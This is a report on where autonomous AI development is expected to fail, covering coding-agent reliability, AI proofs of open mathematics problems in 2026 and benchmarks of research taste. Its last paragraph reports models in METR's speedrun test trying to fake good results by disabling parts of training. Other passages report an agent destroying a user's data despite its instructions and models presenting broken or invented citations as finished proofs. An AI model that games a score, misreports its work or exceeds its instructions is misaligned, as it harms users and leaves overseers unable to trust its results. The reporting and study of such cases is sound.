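# Where autonomous AI is expected to fail first: novel research and safety-critical software

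## What is autonomous AI development, and where is it expected to fail first?

Autonomous AI development means that an AI system carries out a whole software or research task, including deciding that it is finished, without a person checking or correcting the steps. For software, these systems are coding agents, which read, write, run and change code over many steps. Many engineers and researchers expect autonomy to fail first on novel problems, for which neither a solution nor a close model of one has been published, and on safety-critical software, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage.

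Safety-critical software includes the flight-control program that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of an aircraft's wing and tail surfaces, the program behind a car's anti-lock brakes, and the one that calculates the dose in an insulin pump. The definition excludes a car's music player and most software that moves money, though engineers express much the same worry about software that moves money.

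For safety-critical software, the main worry is reliability. Jason Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that people who extrapolate from a 90% reliable agent are looking at the wrong number. Going from 90% to 99% means cutting failures from one in ten to one in a hundred. Errors also compound. If C is the chance that the model gets a step right, and P is the chance that something catches a wrong step before the damage spreads, then a step ends well with probability R = C + (1 − C)P, and n independent steps all end well with probability Rⁿ. With C at 0.99 and P at 0.9, R is 0.999, which Gorman thinks is far better than most development teams have ever managed. Even so, a thousand steps would all end well only about 37% of the time.

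How serious a barrier this is depends on what Gorman means when he writes that each further step, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, is "just as hard again". If each step takes about the same amount of work, reaching 99.999% takes five times as much as reaching 90%, which is expensive but affordable for an aircraft maker. If each step takes as much work as all the earlier ones together, the total doubles every time, and the barrier is real. The compounding calculation also underrates agents that go back and repair their own mistakes. Gorman's conclusion is milder than his title, since he suspects that the cheapest arrangement keeps a human in the loop.

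In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, grants that coding agents can be astonishing in very skilled hands, but objects to using them without skilled people in charge. His example is a user who lost data after trusting that the agent's built-in instructions would restrain it, and who found that the agent followed them often but not always. Marcus expects that "eventually people will lose lives". He also cites the software engineer Gergely Orosz, who says the tools can be fully trusted only under supervision, in domains where the user already has experience. By that standard, a novel problem is about the worst case, since no user has experience of it.

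Roman Zednik of Tricentis, a company that sells software-testing tools, told Verdict that a small AI-generated change can have unpredictable effects on the wider system, especially at banks, insurers and telecoms companies. Zednik has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but it is a common one. The claim that AI will fail first at novel work is more often assumed than argued for. For example, MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article about a paper on the obstacles to AI software engineering, opens with an imagined future in which AI does the drudgery and people keep the "genuinely novel problems".

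By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, said at Davos in January 2026 that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end (Rahul M, 2026, *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*). That would be January 2027 at the latest, though he added that there was a lot of uncertainty. Ryan Dahl, who created the widely used programming system Node.js, declared the era of humans writing code over (HNGN, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months*). Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, thought the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of 2026 (Munis, 2026, *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*).

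Amodei's position is more qualified than the headlines suggest. In remarks to the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, reported in NDTV's *'Coding Is Going Away First, Then Software Engineering'* (2026), he said that AI would take over coding first and that end-to-end software engineering would take longer. People would still design products, work out what users need and manage teams of AI systems. He also said that someone who does 5% of a task while AI does the other 95% becomes 20 times more productive. That holds only if nobody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes 15% of the time the whole task used to take, the person spends 20% of the old time and becomes only five times more productive. For safety-critical software, much of the dispute is about how long this checking takes.

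### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The ladder below is a rough one.

| What the AI does | What a person still does |
|---|---|
| Suggests the next line or two | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| Writes a function or a file on request | Reads it, fits it in and tests it |
| Changes many files, runs the tests and proposes the result | Sets the task, reads the change and approves it |
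| Makes changes and merges them into the main program | Watches how the product behaves and steps in when it breaks |
| Builds, tests and releases a system, and judges when it is done | Sets the goal |

Only the bottom row describes full autonomy. Much of the profession seems to have reached the middle row. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* surveyed more than 300 software developers, and most described a shift from writing code to instructing agents.

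The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to where a developer stands on this ladder. Fortune (2026) quotes Cherny as saying that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, including 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before. A pull request is a proposed change that normally waits for approval before it joins the main program, so a developer can have AI write all of their code and still be in the middle row. This volume may make careful review difficult, since a developer reading 22 changes in an eight-hour day would have under 22 minutes for each.

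In their newsletter essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction. In what they call true vibe coding, the user tells the agent what to do but doesn't supervise it or review the code, perhaps because they lack the skill. In agentic engineering, the engineer uses the same agent but stays in control and is responsible for the output. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum with no sharp boundary between them. A vibe coder in effect grants the agent the autonomy of the bottom rows, whether or not the agent is fit for it. The ladder therefore measures what people leave unchecked, not the agent's skill.

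This report is about AI that writes software, which is also different from AI that runs inside a product. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sells a tool that uses AI to help physicians diagnose and treat sepsis sooner. That AI runs during the patient's care, and its errors are errors of judgement about that patient. When a coding agent writes the dosing program for a pump, the AI doesn't have to be running when someone uses the pump. The program is ordinary code, which engineers can read, test and sometimes prove correct.

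### Three ways to fall short

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write that dosing program without human involvement. The agent may be unable to write it. It may write a correct program nineteen times in twenty, which would be reliable enough for a game but not for a pump. Or it may write a correct program every time, but the company still cannot sell the pump because a regulator, an insurer or the company's own engineers require a person to approve the program first.

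These problems call for different remedies. An agent that cannot do the task needs more ability. An inconsistent agent needs to become more consistent, or needs a system around it that catches its bad runs. If approval is missing, a better model may change nothing, and either the evidence that approvers accept or the rules that bind them must change. Yet all three problems look the same from outside the company, because in each case an engineer is still reading the code. The engineer's presence is equally weak evidence that AI cannot do the engineer's work and that only red tape stands in the way. Gorman and Marcus are mostly describing inconsistency, while Amodei's forecast is mostly about ability, so all three could be right.

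### Four candidate explanations

Autonomous AI is expected to fail first on novel problems and critical software, and the oldest suspected reason is lack of precedent. Models learn from what people have already written, so they should do worst on problems unlike anything in that record. The simple form of this argument is hard to defend after 2026, when AI settled many famous open problems in mathematics.

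Another possible explanation is that the stakes are higher in safety-critical software. An error rate that is acceptable in a photo app is intolerable in a brake controller. If so, the agent performs no worse on critical software but must meet a higher standard.

Another possible cause is the lack of a quick check. With a proof checker or a good test suite, an agent can find out within minutes whether an answer is right and try again until it is. Developers can also train models on the same signal. Both advantages disappear when checking an answer takes years of use or an expert's judgement.

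The last limit is lack of permission. Law, liability or professional custom may require a named person to approve the result, however good it is. The boundary then moves when legislators, courts or professional bodies change the rules.

Some cases separate the effect of precedent from that of easy checking. A famous conjecture has no precedent for its solution, but a proof of it may be quick to check. A new brake controller has decades of close precedent, but the stakes are high and checking it is slow. AI should reach autonomy on the brake controller first if precedent matters more, and on the conjecture first if ease of checking does. Stakes and permission are harder to separate, because governments write rules mostly where the stakes are high. Epic's sepsis tool is a partial exception, since high stakes alone did not keep hospitals from adopting it, though it is AI inside a product and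 so only an analogy. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers have used the tool since 2017, and that it did not have to pass review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, before use.

Developers might also be able to buy precedent. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) proposes that for any human task AI cannot yet do, developers pay enough people to be recorded doing it and add the recordings to the next training run. This could work for skills that are common but unpublished, such as keeping a bank's in-house systems running. It would help less with unsolved problems, because nobody can yet be recorded solving them.

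### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that stakes and permission slow AI adoption, starting with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the term doesn't imply a small impact. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and people and organisations adopting those products, with a speed limit at each stage. They analyse highly consequential tasks separately, arguing that adoption in safety-critical areas trails capability by decades because errors are costly and because organisations, institutions and regulators change slowly. They present this account as a description, a prediction and a prescription, so their apparent forecast of slow adoption is partly a recommendation.

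Their later writing mostly sharpens the claim. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI itself, so no improvement in its design can remove them. In medicine, for example, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation overlap, so a doctor who wanted to hand decisions to a chatbot would run into several barriers at once. They had attributed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but now accept that it has a real cause, since companies can put new capabilities in front of everyone at once. They also concede that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) repeats the condition that the framework holds unless and until some such discontinuity arrives. In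 a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still gave a timescale of decades.

The essay on software engineers is the main extension of the theory. Software is a demanding case because it has few regulatory barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team will answer for. They say AI has compressed execution and left the other two largely unchanged. Their best figure comes from a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which AI agents brought an eightfold rise in lines of code but only 30% more releases. This gap fits their account, but it would also appear if much of the extra code were padding or if teams put more into each release, so it doesn't by itself show that human judgement is the bottleneck.

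Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims about delivery that are in tension. They write that limits in AI's capability are not why the two ends have resisted it, but also that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping critical code without full testing and understanding would threaten a team's existence. These claims are consistent only if reliability is separate from capability. In that case, the delivery barrier is partly technical, and more reliable agents would lower it. The rest would remain because it is the part they want societies to keep on purpose, through norms, law and policy that hold a person accountable.

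Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Marcus about incidents in which an agent destroys data. Marcus sees them as a predictable result of releasing immature technology too fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such stories go viral because the carelessness behind them is unusual. Neither side can show how common such carelessness is, and Narayanan and Kapoor count the lack of figures on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work among the most critical gaps in the data.

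## Can AI solve problems that have no known pattern?

People who argue that AI cannot solve novel problems usually start from how language models are trained. Training begins with the model learning to predict each next fragment of a huge body of human writing. They conclude that anything the model writes later must come from patterns in that text, so it can rearrange what people already know but cannot go beyond it. If they are right, the model should always fail at a problem that needs an idea nobody has written down.

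Mathematics is a good test of the argument because mathematicians can usually establish whether a solution is new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought on Christmas Day 2025 that a model had solved a problem left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

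In early 2026 some leading mathematicians still doubted that AI could solve problems with no known pattern. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. Lauren Williams of Harvard said in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was, at least for now, weak on problems far from those already solved.

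However, the fact that AI rearranges existing material does not by itself limit what it can solve. Every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by known rules, so every proof is a rearrangement, including the ones humans write. Rearranging would limit AI only if models could not reach combinations far from their training text. Whether they can depends on what developers do after a model has learned to imitate.

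### How checked answers lead beyond the training text

The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Developers give it many problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a theorem whose proof must pass a proof checker. The model attempts each problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make the choices behind right attempts more likely and those behind wrong ones less likely. The model's starting tendencies come from human text, but the checker's marks determine which ones are strengthened, so no one needs to have written down a successful solution for the model to learn it.

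Models keep some of their starting tendencies. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make each problem sound easier than it was. The model may have struggled because, in human writing, a solution almost never follows the statement that a problem is open. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard prompt for its October results included an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

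Training makes a good attempt more likely, but the chance can still be small. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. On average, three of the 300 attempts will be right. Someone who picks one at random is still right only 1% of the time, so the extra attempts help little without a checker to identify the correct ones. The checker must also be very accurate. If it wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred, it will pass about three bad answers along with the three good ones, and an answer that passes will have only about a 50% chance of being right.

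If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, 300 attempts give about a 0.03% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about three million attempts. The attempts may also not be independent. If all 300 start from the same wrong idea, they are closer to one attempt than to 300.

The formula makes the argument about recombination more precise. Precedent should raise p, since a model is more likely to try methods that resemble those it has seen. More computing raises n, and a checker makes a large n useful. An unprecedented solution is out of reach only when p is so small that no feasible n can make up for it.

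People were working this way well before the famous results. Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy of the chatbot look for faults in it, and repeat until he had something workable. He said he could not verify the result himself, so he and Barreto found mathematicians who could. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The team attempted only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, which an automatic checker needs.

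### The record of 2026

On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model produced the first historically significant AI proof by disproving Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, which is that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The model built a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close.

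In July, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map shows whether the map is reversible near a given point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map. One can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Fields medallist Terence Tao of UCLA noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

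OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results from its model Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the computing for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, including the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. In September, the company's internal model solved one of these in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times (2026). It was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

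On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, grouped by the 372 problems they address. It had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and reported solutions to at least 372, or a little over 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions count, the success rate is about 6%. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ordinary use of OpenAI's best public service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

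A success rate of 6% or 9% on problems that experts had not solved, often for decades, would have seemed absurdly high a year earlier. But OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, and it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. The failures matter a great deal for the argument about recombination, and nobody outside the company can tell what kind of problems they were. If the 3,600 or so unsolved problems were mostly ones that need new theory, the argument would keep some force. If they looked much like the solved ones, the model had probably just run out of attempts.

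The release also shows that a model can check its own work fairly well without a formal checker. The Indian Express reports that about 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, the most widely used proof checker. Only the model had checked the others before mathematicians read the papers. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, all because of one sign error, and had repaired 14 others. More errors may turn up, since many of the papers are over 100 pages long, but mathematicians had strong reasons to find them quickly.

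On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge and Claude had written the proof in 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that a panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

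The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about autonomy than the October release, although it is the most impressive result of the year. Alpöge steered the search, working with Claude for about six weeks according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude far outpaced him. Most of the October results, by contrast, came from one standard prompt. One of the few exceptions was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI did not use its usual procedure.

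### Tests that count the failures

Companies announce successes, so a list of famous results cannot show how often AI fails. Two projects were set up to record failures as well as successes. One of them, First Proof, is run by a group of mathematicians and gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The team first confirmed that several less powerful models could not solve any of the problems in half an hour. Between 28 May and 1 June, the team ran four systems itself, with no human help once a run had started. Thirty expert referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only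 minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, and Momus also had faults during its run. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The UCLA team's program, which calls the model many times, cost about 40 times as much as the model alone but solved the same number of problems. The extra attempts seem to have helped little, perhaps because no proof checker was available to pick out the good ones.

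Precedent clearly helped three systems solve a problem about paper Möbius bands. They translated the proof of a closely related theorem that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had recently published, and two of them did not cite his paper. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might work on it for years. The problem was not novel by this report's definition, because a close model of the solution existed. However, on a problem about randomly disturbed equations, ProofCouncil found a different approach from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result.

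How long a problem took people was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Two mathematicians spent four to five months of serious effort on a problem about lattices that two AI systems solved essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth of MIT needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem cited a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of his earlier papers, which contains no such theorem.

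That failure was an extreme case of a problem the referees saw repeatedly. The solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. Some of the other 22 were openly incomplete, but several presented a broken argument as a finished proof. An AI that produces proofs like these still needs a reliable checker before it can work on the problem unsupervised.

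Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes a different approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which tests AI on problems nobody has solved. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), an editorial board of mathematicians helped sort the problems by significance, so that a trivial success counts for less than a major one. Epoch runs each new leading model four times on every problem, with web search, programming tools and a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) of output per run. It includes a solution in the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

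AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems by around August, mostly less interesting ones, according to an author comment beneath the Understanding AI article on mathematicians. This is the latest available score, but it predates the October release, so it probably understates what AI can now do. It also reflects only four runs per problem, far fewer than 300. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would solve a given problem only about 4% of the time in four runs.

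A third count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from the whole field. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. Mentions measure a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty, but ranking by mentions prevents AI companies from choosing the list after seeing the results. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it measures what has become solvable, and only partly what AI solves alone.

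Counterexamples were a minority of AI's results in the analysis. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, 78 of 372 results, or 21%. These shares matter because people often discount AI's record by attributing it mainly to counterexamples, such as the unit distance and Jacobian results. A counterexample needs only one object with the right properties, which suits a machine that can make many guesses and check them. If AI succeeded mainly in this way, its success would be little evidence that it can construct a general argument.

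AI can therefore go beyond its training text. Precedent still matters, as the Möbius problem shows, but a lack of precedent alone does not stop AI when the question is precise and the answer can be checked. Even then, the checker must check the right question. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a volunteer project in which agents produced valid Lean proofs of problems that someone had mistranslated into Lean. A wrong specification causes the same problem in software.

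### New proofs and new ideas

A more careful version of the argument is still defensible. In this version, AI proves new theorems by combining known techniques but cannot yet produce a new concept or theory. As of July, Epoch AI thought that even the best AI results had only applied known techniques.

The October papers mostly recombine known ideas, although the combinations were often remarkable. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he has a favourite trick, which he borrowed from one branch of mathematics and has used in unexpected places. He found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is true, human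 mathematicians also mostly recombine known ideas, and an AI that does this well does not obviously fall short of them.

The partial Riemann result is a harder case. The full hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver of the strip that kept getting narrower. OpenAI's model excluded an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the proof used many things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

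Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, a Fields medallist also at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough. In March, Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a connection, since he describes the argument as a descendant of one Stepanov had used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, but this is a guess until people have digested the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have cut the proof's code from 17 million lines to 300,000 or fewer.

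Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup, told Globes in *Approaching super-intelligence* that the tools Claude used to prove Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about the limits of computation, would never have occurred to a human mathematician. He compared them to the strange but winning moves of a Go program. However, he credits Claude with choosing the tools, not with inventing them, so his example does not show an AI creating new concepts.

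A new concept is a different kind of achievement because it changes which questions people can ask. Nobody can subtract three from two before someone has thought of negative numbers. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, so the proof is a small part of what he achieved. A benchmark that stated the theorem would give the AI much of his contribution in the question.

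Every result in the 2026 record started from a question that people had already stated, so the record provides little evidence about whether AI can develop new concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks. Some people think developers could train AI to do this. In the comments under the Understanding AI article, one reader argued that theory building is closer to art than to problem solving, and the writer replied that a program could reward definitions that many later proofs use. He got the idea from Axiom and acknowledged that the company has an interest in its being true. The weakness is that later proofs take time to appear, so the reward would arrive more slowly than a proof checker's verdict. Slow feedback is also the main difficulty in training research taste.

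Many mathematicians think the race to solve stated problems is a mistake. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter, titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* according to Hindustan Times, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. The signatories warned that AI companies, by using open problems to test their models, might close off lines of inquiry before these had produced new techniques, questions or understanding. In a lecture on 9 October, Tao described open problems as lighthouses that guide exploration, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. On this view, optimising for problem solving alone now harms mathematics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding in *Slopocalypse* (2026) and accuses OpenAI of carpet-bombing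 the field.

OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI refused, saying such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more sympathetic to the critics, and wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has little patience with a separate group that condemned the October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. He compares their objection to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. He also expects people who come to understand the ideas in the papers to be able to do new things with them.

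These disagreements are mostly about what mathematics is for, and the critics can accept that AI can solve hard problems. The letter also predicts that solutions may arrive without new techniques, and the early evidence on that is mixed. Soon after the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, so the result did open a line of inquiry. But Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can.

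## Can AI choose research questions and judge results that cannot be checked quickly?

Someone proving a stated theorem knows what would count as success, but most research begins before the question has been chosen. A scientist has to decide what is worth asking, design an experiment that could answer it and interpret the result, and may not learn for years whether those choices were good. The skill of making these choices well is usually called research taste.

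AI systems could check hundreds of attempts in mathematics, but this is impractical when feedback is slow. If a laboratory experiment takes three months, 300 attempts in a row take 75 years, and a laboratory that can run ten at once still needs seven and a half years. The same delay slows reinforcement learning.

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute for a checker, but experts disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and two researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If every pair has a right answer, and researchers find it equally often and make their mistakes independently, then each researcher is right about 62% of the time. A model that learned from one of them would therefore get the wrong signal on about 38% of pairs. Developers who can afford enough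 experts can average out random mistakes in training, but the model would still learn any mistakes the experts share.

In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker when the work needed strategic judgement. Most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, as Understanding AI points out, so a high score is weak evidence of strategic judgement.

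### Designing experiments

AI has done best at the part of research taste that is closest to solving a stated problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each problem came with a score to maximise, so participants did not have to choose the question. They differed in how well they designed experiments and learned from them.

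To keep coding skill out of the comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn had one coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run every participant's experiments. The participant described an experiment in words, the agent ran it on a single high-end processor and reported the result, and the participant designed the next one. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours of processor time or five days had passed. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

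The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Taste was measured by how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Over six runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing all participants on the other seven gave almost the same figure.

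The interval is wide because there were few tasks and the multiplier often varied enormously between them, but its lower end is still above the best expert. The comparison is also strict on the model, since it sets a typical run against the best of several human attempts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. The evidence for other models is weaker. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval went down to 0.76, so it may be worse than the best experts.

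Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. When each improvement takes much more computation than the one before, a model that reaches the expert's score in half the time will improve only slightly in the remaining time.

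One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at raising a score that somebody else has chosen, and Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this. They designed the tasks to be easy to check, typically in under ten minutes, and they say they did not measure the choice of problem. On four of the tasks, they also hid the score and gave the models a vaguer description of the goal. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the vaguer version, so people's scores might have fallen just as much.

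Without the score, the models built their own tests, much as a researcher would. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Models may therefore be able to supply part of a missing check, at least when they have a fair idea of what it should measure.

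Another complaint is that the models only tuned and recombined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% altered a known component. Forty hours on one processor probably leaves anyone little room to invent a new component.

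Improvements are harder to find once people have made the easy ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI agents had to spend to make the same progress. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of those hours going into ideas that failed. METR priced this work at roughly $2,500 but stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

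METR then let AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record that the volunteers had reached in March 2026. It used the results to estimate each model's expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person would achieve more improvement than the agent for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the human work on the whole project was worth about $250,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, and especially liked one from GPT-5.5, but called most of the rest parameter tweaking. The models also tried several times to fake a good result, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

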